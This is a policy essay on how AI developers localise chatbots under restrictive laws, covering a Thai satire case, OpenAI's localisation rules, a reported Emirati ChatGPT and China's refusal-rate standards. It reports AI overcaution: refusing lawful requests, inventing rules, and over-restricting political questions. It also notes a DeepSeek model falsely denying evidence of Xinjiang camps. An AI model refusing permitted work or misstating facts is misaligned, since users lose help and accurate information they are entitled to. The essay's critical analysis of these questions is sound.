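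Later technical work makes pluralism easier to build but doesn't settle who decides which norms a model follows. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with separate models for particular communities and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives. A developer might then not need regional versions for contested questions, since users everywhere could read the same range of views. But this doesn't help when a law forbids one of the views, or when the user wants a single piece of writing, such as a poem.

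Checking whose values a regional version follows is also difficult. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) extends steerable pluralism to organisations with their own decision policies. In one domain, models reached similarly accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding. A national version could likewise answer every test question acceptably but weigh considerations quite differently on the next question.

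### A Thai user asks for satire of the king

The argument from context is that a poem that is harmless in London can be dangerous in Bangkok. Suppose a woman in Bangkok asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about the king of Thailand. Insulting him is punishable by three to fifteen years in prison. The model could refuse, write the poem after warning her, or write it without comment.

If a model refuses to write a poem that would be legally risky for a woman in Thailand to publish, she can still write her own. If the model gives no reason, she learns nothing about the risk and may post her version. Refusing also treats writing a poem the same as publishing it, when she may only want to read it and delete it. And if the model refuses because of the subject rather than her location, it will also refuse a Thai student in Melbourne.

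Writing the poem without mentioning the legal risk treats her as an adult who knows her own country's laws, and most Thai adults surely know this one. A teenager or a foreigner who has just moved there may not. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission. A possible fifteen-year sentence seems like that kind of information.

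The best response for her is a short warning followed by the poem. The model could tell her that Thai law punishes insults to the king with up to fifteen years in prison, that sharing the poem could lead to prosecution, and that police might find it on her phone. If she already knows this, the warning takes only a few seconds to read. It is also useful to the student in Melbourne, who may fly home at the end of term.

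The Oversight Board found that models sometimes invent rules, so a developer should have a Thai lawyer check the wording of any warning. An exaggerated warning could scare people away from lawful criticism, and users would soon stop reading warnings attached to every political question. An essay comparing Thailand's constitution with Sweden's, for example, probably doesn't need one.

Concern for the user's safety is therefore a reason to warn her rather than refuse. But a warning doesn't protect the developer, because Thai authorities could treat the company as the author of the poem. A developer that refuses in Thailand for this reason is relying on the legal argument, and should tell the user so instead of claiming to protect her.

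Context can justify a refusal when the danger falls on other people. The man who wanted to read his poem through a loudspeaker outside a mosque would have put the worshippers at risk without giving them a choice. A protest flyer is an intermediate case, since readers who join the protest could be arrested but can decide whether to go. A sentence on the flyer about the risk of arrest would help them more than a refusal.

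### A restricted model or none

The argument from access is that a restricted model can be better than what people would otherwise have. If the government blocks the service, people lose it for homework, translation and medical questions as well as for satire. A domestic substitute that the government builds or approves may withhold far more. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused lawful political requests about Chinese cities far more often than American models did.

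OpenAI makes a version of this argument. It points out that few countries can build the most advanced models themselves, and reports that governments want "sovereign AI" adapted to their own needs, not just translated. Its example is a ChatGPT pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods, so pupils presumably get help that matches what their teachers expect. Hardly anyone would object, although a history curriculum also affects which events get the most attention. The pilot is good evidence that localisation can be useful, but we can infer little from it about what a developer would do if a government demanded censorship.

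The access argument works only if a ban is likely, but X has ignored the order against Grok's whole account for more than a year and still operates in Turkey. Also, if one small restriction is better than a ban, so is the next, and the developer can end up with a model that withholds as much as the state's own would have. Such a model may mislead people more than the state's, because users who distrust a state chatbot may trust a famous foreign one. The argument is therefore much stronger when the restriction is narrow and users can see what is missing.

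### What OpenAI allows to change

OpenAI has published the most specific rules on this subject. The table combines its February 2026 statement on localisation with the October 2025 text of the *Model Spec*. OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to localisation.

| Feature | OpenAI's rule |
| --- | --- |
| Language, accent and tone | May change |
| Curriculum and teaching methods | May change, as in Estonia |
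| Content that local law forbids | The model may omit it, but must tell the user |
| Information added because of local law | The model must identify it |
| Substance or balance of facts | May not change |
| Safety-critical information | Must stay easy to get |
| Help with persecution, mass surveillance or severe violence | Forbidden in every country |

Whenever the model omits information, its response must include a notice of what type of information was removed and why, without revealing the content. A general statement on OpenAI's website isn't enough.

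The *Model Spec* ranks instructions at five levels of authority (root, system, developer, user and guideline). When two conflict, the higher one takes precedence. The ban on hateful content about religious groups is a root rule, which no local deployment can disable. It protects people rather than doctrines, much as Resolution 16/18 does. Complying with local law is a system rule, so deployers and users can't override it.

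Legal compliance must be consistent with OpenAI's red-line principles. One of these is that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". A law against criticising the head of state arguably erodes that participation, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether it would refuse to enforce such a law, or how much erosion would be too much.

### Whether an omission changes the balance of facts

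Suppose a user in Turkey asks ChatGPT what is known about a deputy minister. News reports support five points, three about his career and two about alleged stock market manipulation. A court has ordered the removal of the two allegations. (An Istanbul court has issued a similar order against Grok.) ChatGPT gives the three points about his career and adds a notice that it has left out allegations against an official because of a court order.

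Every sentence in the answer is true, but the answer has become a flattering account of his career. The notice is useful because it tells the user to look elsewhere, but it doesn't make the answer balanced, because she still can't tell whether the allegations are serious or well supported.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists concealing relevant facts and leaving out certain viewpoints among the ways a model can wrongly steer a user. One of its examples is an answer about Tiananmen Square that praises the square's cultural importance and omits the massacre. The answer about the deputy minister is better, because it admits that something is missing. But OpenAI promised that localisation wouldn't change the balance, so letting users know when it has doesn't keep that promise.

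The promise is easier to keep for satire. If ChatGPT refuses to write a rude poem about the Thai king but still answers questions about his wealth and his role in politics, the user loses some entertainment but no facts. Models could follow many restrictions on insulting rulers or religions without withholding facts, provided the law really is limited to insults, but they can't do the same with orders to remove factual claims.

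The contradiction comes partly from how OpenAI worded its February statement. The *Model Spec* says localisation may never override any principle above the guideline level "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement repeats the rule without the exception, then describes legal omissions a few lines later. Together, the two documents mean that localisation won't change the balance of facts unless a law requires it. This policy is coherent, but it is a much weaker promise than the February wording suggests. The February statement also lists objectivity among the "binding rules", but the Spec makes it a user-level default, which ranks below legal compliance.

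OpenAI could reduce the damage by having the model decline a question whenever the lawful part of the answer would mislead. The user would then get only a notice, with no description of the deputy minister. The *Model Spec* supports this, since it requires the model to avoid undermining users' ability to form informed opinions. But declining also withholds the three legal points, so it makes sense only when the omission would distort the rest. OpenAI's rule also doesn't cover a government that bans the notice as well as the content. OpenAI would then have to break its promise, break the law, or stop answering such questions there.

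OpenAI also hasn't made clear which users the promise covers. Its localisation commitments apply to products it offers directly to consumers, and it only encourages deployers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them. ChatGPT Edu, the product in the Estonian pilot, is presumably such a subscription, so the students in OpenAI's own example may not be covered. But the system rule on local law, which deployers can't override, also requires disclosure of omissions made for legal reasons. OpenAI should state which of the two prevails.

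OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. But post-training can also change a model, and OpenAI reportedly uses it to make national versions, including one for the United Arab Emirates. The company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A user who gets an unexplained refusal therefore can't tell from the rules alone whether content was omitted for legal reasons without the expected notice or refused because of an ordinary training error.

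### What other developers have published

Anthropic, Google and Meta have publicly committed to international human rights law. They also tell users not to break local laws, as does xAI. These positions conflict only when a local law violates human rights. Holding both doesn't settle whether the model should then follow the law, whether the restriction should apply only in that country, or whether users should be told about it.

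xAI differs from the other three in having had no hate speech policy when researchers reviewed the companies in 2025. This gives its users more freedom, but it also leaves them without a written standard to cite when the company changes Grok under pressure, as it did that July.

Google, Meta and xAI's sister business X have sometimes restricted other people's content only in the country that objected. Anthropic runs no social network or search engine, so it has no comparable record. This history doesn't show how the companies would handle a model's answers, which involve no post to hide or account holder to notify. A user in Bangkok whose chatbot refuses to write about the king needs to know whether the cause is Thai law, company policy or an unintended effect of training, and she can't learn that from a general commitment to human rights.

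## How restrictive governments can capture a regional version

A developer that adapts its model for one country has to keep negotiating with that country's government. The first request may be narrow and lawful, such as a ban on insulting the monarch. But a government that has obtained one change can ask for another, and it may eventually capture the regional version, which means controlling the model's speech rules for its own political ends.

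The American law professor Danielle Citron described a similar process on social networks in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018). After terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, European officials threatened the companies with new laws. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code of conduct with the European Commission, promising to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. That December they announced a shared database of digital fingerprints of extremist images and videos, so that each company could find files the others had banned.

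Citron argues that the companies were giving in to government pressure and that the restrictions would probably grow. Terms such as "hate speech" and "extremist material" are vague enough to cover news and political criticism, and the companies enforced the new rules worldwide through their terms of service. Her evidence that governments applied pressure is stronger than her evidence that the restrictions would grow, which she mostly presents as a risk. But she wrote about democracies with independent courts, and a restrictive government faces fewer obstacles to expanding restrictions.

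### How the pressure builds

Capture often begins with a threat to cut the company off from its users. Reuters reported in April 2020 that Vietnam's state-owned telecom companies had taken Facebook's local servers offline for about seven weeks early that year, which made the site very slow. Facebook then agreed to restrict many more posts that the government considered hostile to the state. Facebook reported 834 restrictions in Vietnam in the first half of 2020, up from 77 in the previous six months (Amnesty International, 2020, *Let Us Breathe!*).

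In August the government asked for more concessions, and when Facebook didn't fully comply, officials threatened to shut it down, according to a second Reuters report in November. A Facebook official complained that the company had kept its side of the April agreement. But Facebook had already shown that threats worked, so the government had good reason to make another.

Vague laws make the company's position harder because it has to guess what the government wants. When Google opened a censored search engine in China in January 2006, the authorities gave it no list of sites to block. *Google's China Problem (and China's Google Problem)* (Thompson, 2006) describes how Google's engineers set up a computer inside China that tried foreign websites one after another. If the national firewall blocked a site, Google added it to its own blacklist.

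An AI developer can't use a firewall to find out which sentences are forbidden. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed a government review for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked other developers, guessed, adjusted the model and passed on its second attempt, after months.

A company that has to guess what a government will tolerate will usually restrict too much, since it risks a penalty only for allowing too much. In *Missing Links* (2023), the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compared censorship rules on search engines and other services in China. Baidu, the Chinese market leader, had more rules than Microsoft's Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. The researchers couldn't determine why Microsoft's rules were broader. A foreign company may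 have a poorer sense of what the authorities will tolerate.

The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell users who ask about gay rights that their request violates local law. Asking a question doesn't promote anything, so by responding this way OpenAI would extend a ban on advocacy to cover information, without any official having asked it to.

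Officials also have reasons to avoid written orders, which a company can challenge in court and journalists can count. In January 2022 London's police asked Meta to review a drill rapper's track on Instagram. Meta removed it under its own rule against veiled threats, although no court had found the track illegal, and the Oversight Board later overturned the decision. The Board learned through a freedom of information request that the police had asked platforms to review 286 pieces of music in a year, all of them drill, and that platforms had removed 255. An informal request to an AI developer would leave even less trace, because users might not notice a change in the model's answers, whereas the musician knew that his track had disappeared.

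Finally, other governments may ask for the same terms. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and threatened fines of up to 50 million euros. Mchangama and Fiss found in *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019) that at least 13 countries, including Russia and Venezuela, had adopted or proposed broadly similar rules. Courts in those two countries protect speakers far less than Germany's do. The comparison isn't exact, because these governments copied a law rather than a deal with a company. The AI equivalent would be a government asking OpenAI for whatever it has given the United Arab Emirates.

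### The Emirati version of ChatGPT

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a partnership with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi in the UAE. The companies said they would offer products suited to "the nuances of the region", according to The National's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI teams up with Abu Dhabi's G42* (2023). In May 2025 OpenAI, in coordination with the US government, began offering to help governments build data centres and to provide a customised ChatGPT for their citizens. Countries choosing between American and Chinese systems would care how much OpenAI was willing to customise, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

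On 6 February 2026 the news site Semafor published Albergotti's report that the two companies were building a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. Its claims come from sources of very different weight:

| Claim | Source |
| --- | --- |
| The version is for use by the UAE's government | OpenAI officials |
| It will accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
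| The UAE hopes it will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One unnamed person who worked on the project |
| The global ChatGPT will remain available, with notices where Emirati law forbids content | Reported as OpenAI's plan, with no source named |

OpenAI has therefore confirmed the intended users but not the political line or the speech restrictions. The unnamed sources said details were still under discussion and the version "may come with content restrictions". The UAE's hope for a political line doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to it. On the same day, OpenAI published its localisation policy, which names Estonia as a pilot country and mentions "other countries", but doesn't name the UAE.

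A government can reasonably decide how a drafting tool for its officials describes its policies, since it already decides this for official letters. But "government use" could also include a ministry's chatbot that answers the public. A resident who asked it about an imprisoned critic might get the monarchy's position from a product with a trusted American brand. OpenAI's promise not to change facts might not help her, because it covers only the company's own consumer products.

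The UAE is also a source of money for OpenAI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that G42 backs. MGX bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met some of Abu Dhabi's leading state-backed funds while trying to raise at least $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). The report on the Emirati version appeared about two weeks later.

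MGX was then one of six investors that co-led the $122 billion round OpenAI (2026) closed on 31 March. It was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). In November, a group of Emirati investors that includes MGX was expected to commit several billion dollars to OpenAI's next round and become its largest investor. TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, a brief item on a Chinese technology site, attributes this only to unspecified reports. It adds that OpenAI had cut the round by at least a third, to no more than $20 billion.

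None of this shows that an investor asked for a change to ChatGPT. In March MGX was one investor among dozens, and Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank anchored the round. But the investments mean that the UAE could put pressure on OpenAI by investing less generously, without threatening to block ChatGPT. That kind of pressure is harder to detect than Vietnam's, because nothing goes offline and nobody outside the negotiations can tell why an investor hesitates.

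OpenAI and Abu Dhabi have become much closer since February. On 2 November 2026 Altman and the crown prince attended the signing of four agreements, described in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the state news agency's text:

- The Abu Dhabi government is translating some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can apply, so that they can help officials check permit applications. A pilot on food imports is already running, and officials make the final decisions.
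- The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations.
- Mubadala, a sovereign investor, will use them to analyse investments.
- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will work with OpenAI for five years to spread the use of AI in government, business and education.

Neither this text nor *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a localised ChatGPT or limits on speech. A senior Abu Dhabi official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, that the partnership began early in 2026. That date fits the February report, but he may have meant only the permit work. It is therefore not publicly known whether the special version exists yet, or how it will respond.

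Checking food imports raises no obvious speech problem. The five-year agreement deserves more attention because it includes schools. If OpenAI and G42 build a version with a political line for officials and later give it to pupils, its audience will grow in the way Citron feared, without any new restriction. The government's computing for the permits project runs in data centres inside the UAE. This keeps sensitive data in the country, but it puts hardware that OpenAI's service depends on within the government's reach, as Facebook's servers were in Vietnam.

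Albergotti himself expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media, because models are unpredictable, users can trick them into breaking their rules, and dissidents could distribute small open models that run on a phone. He is probably right about determined users. But most officials and pupils will use whatever their ministry or school provides, and a government that controls that version doesn't need to control every other model.

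### China's system of complete control

China's government can set rules for a model without negotiating, because no company may offer a chatbot to the public there without meeting its requirements. The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids output that incites subversion of state power or separatism, harms the country's image or undermines social stability. It also forbids more ordinary categories of content, such as obscenity and ethnic hatred.

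The Measures also treat the provider as the producer of what its model writes, which settles the authorship question that troubled the Turkish authorities. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. The provider of a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register the service's algorithm. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, counted 302 registered generative AI services.

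A phrase like "harms the country's image" is far too vague to train a model on. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, turns it into something a developer can measure. It is formally a recommended standard, but companies have to show regulators that their service is safe, and this is the accepted way of doing so. It grew out of a technical document of February 2024, which listed 31 risks and set the following tests:

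1. *Acceptable answers.* The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
2. *Required refusals.* The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. In a sample of at least 300, it must refuse at least 95%.
3. *Forbidden refusals.* The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and national heroes. In a sample of at least 300, it may refuse no more than 5%.

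Suppose a developer tests its model on 300 questions that call for separatism or the overthrow of the government. If the model answers 16 of them, it fails, and the developer has to retrain it or add a filter and then test it again. The test turns a political rule into a measurable property of the product, so the state can enforce the rule without listing every forbidden sentence or reading any conversations.

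The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing by having the model refuse everything political. A model also fails if it refuses 16 of 300 questions about China's history and institutions, so it has to answer most of them, and in ways the authorities accept. The standard therefore pushes developers towards the official account rather than silence. This may help explain why Chinese models often give evasive answers to political questions in Chinese instead of refusing.

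Even with these numbers, a developer has to guess what will pass, because it writes its own test questions and the regulator can use others. A developer that wants to be sure of passing will train its model to exceed 95%. It has much less reason to worry about lawful questions outside its test bank, so the limit on refusals reduces overcaution but doesn't eliminate it.

China's speech restrictions affect users of Chinese models in other countries, but Chinese law doesn't require this. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that companies develop but don't offer there. The standard tests the service's output, which a filter can change without altering the model's weights. A Chinese developer could therefore keep the restrictions out of the models it releases abroad. However, maintaining two versions costs more, and releasing an uncensored one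 could anger officials even if it is legal.

Unlike this system, a foreign developer's regional version would have a global version that users and researchers could compare it with. A large difference between the two would embarrass the company. Safeguards mostly work by preserving that kind of outside check.

### What the safeguards can stop

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after severe criticism of internet companies' conduct in China. Its implementation guidelines set out how member companies should respond to governments that want content removed. The Oversight Board cites these guidelines as an example for AI developers and adds further recommendations. The table relates seven possible safeguards to the ways a government builds up control.

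| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept only written legal orders | Informal requests | Repressive orders that are lawful locally |
| Read orders narrowly | Restricting more than the law requires | Orders that are clear and broad |
| Notify the user | Hidden restrictions | Laws that forbid the notice |
| Publish demands | Secret deals, including copies of another country's deal | Secrecy orders and pressure through investors |
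| Don't change shared weights | Spread to users in other countries | Any restriction inside the country |
| Make no false statements | Replacing facts with the official account | One-sided omissions |
| State a point of withdrawal | Repeated threats over market access | Demands that stop just short of that point |

Under the GNI's guidelines, companies should ask governments to put demands in writing, stating the legal basis and naming the responsible official, and should keep records of any oral demands. An AI developer would also have to apply this to government requests that cite its own policies. Otherwise an official could do what the London police did and report an answer as a breach of the company's rules. Requiring written orders is most useful in countries where officials would struggle to get a court order. In Turkey, where a judge approved the order against Grok without hearing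 xAI, it mainly gives the company a document to challenge.

Narrow reading means doing what the order requires and nothing more. If a law bans the promotion of homosexuality, the model can still explain the history of gay rights. The GNI also wants companies to ask for clarification of overbroad demands and to challenge them in court. This is risky, because the government may punish a company that misjudges what the law requires. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed an opposition voting app from their Russian app stores after the authorities threatened to prosecute their local employees. A developer without staff in a restrictive country runs less risk when it reads that country's laws narrowly, and should think carefully before opening an office there.

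The Oversight Board wants user notices to cover more than the legally forbidden content that OpenAI has promised to flag. It also wants users to know when company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure has influenced an answer, and which country and restriction are involved. This is the right aim, since a government that can avoid the notice by making its request informally will do so. But a model can't be relied on to explain its refusals. An accurate notice has to come from a filter or instruction that the developer wrote for a particular law, which is another reason not to train such rules into the model.

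Governments can also target the notice itself. In 2012 Google began warning users in China when a search term was likely to trigger blocking. The authorities interfered with the feature, and Google removed it that December. Searches were still blocked after that, but users had less idea why.

Public records help people who never see a notice, such as journalists and users abroad. The Board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests at every stage, from training and fine-tuning to the finished product. The early stages matter because a developer could satisfy a demand during training and have nothing to remove later. The Board had already asked Meta to publish how many government requests rely on national law and how many on Meta's own rules.

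Counts of government demands would be less informative for AI, because a single demand can change every answer on a subject. Developers should therefore publish the text of each demand and a sample of answers from before and after the change. Other governments could use this record to see what they might obtain, but they can also learn that by asking each other, while critics and customers usually can't.

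Citron similarly proposed clear definitions, accountability, detailed transparency and an ombudsman inside the company to examine government requests. The ombudsman would be particularly useful where a government is also an investor, because someone whose job doesn't depend on the next funding round could check whether a change the company calls localisation is really a political concession.

Keeping regional rules out of shared weights is the best protection for users in other countries, and a developer can do it without any government's permission. It still needs testing. In June 2021, Bing showed no images for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square, even to users in the United States. Microsoft blamed human error. The Board recommends that developers also look for restrictions that models have learned unintentionally, and that they describe the risks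 to deployers in standard documents. A separate version like the reported Emirati one keeps regional rules out of shared weights entirely, but its own users may still get only the government's views.

A rule against false statements protects those users better. If a chatbot declines to discuss detention camps in Xinjiang, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. If it tells her there is no evidence of them, as one DeepSeek model did, she may believe it. The rule doesn't prevent selective answers. It would also be hard to follow under the Chinese standard, which limits how often a model may decline questions on subjects where the government insists on its own account. A developer that followed the rule probably couldn't offer a chatbot to the public in China.

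A company could therefore sensibly withdraw if a government ordered it to lie. It could also withdraw if ordered to hide the fact that restrictions exist, or to apply them to users in other countries. Each of these orders would disable one of the other safeguards, and each is specific enough for outsiders to notice if the company complies. A pledge to leave "if censorship becomes excessive" is too vague, because a government can always ask for slightly more.

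Google eventually left China's search market. In January 2010, after a cyberattack from China that targeted the email accounts of human rights activists, it announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine, and in March it redirected users to its Hong Kong site. But in 2018 the Intercept revealed that Google was developing a new censored search engine for China, a project it ended after employees protested. A company can change its mind about a principle when the market is large enough, so a promise to withdraw under stated conditions is more believable if breaking it would hurt the company. Publishing the promise and including it in the contract with the government both help, but it becomes less believable when the company depends on that government's money.
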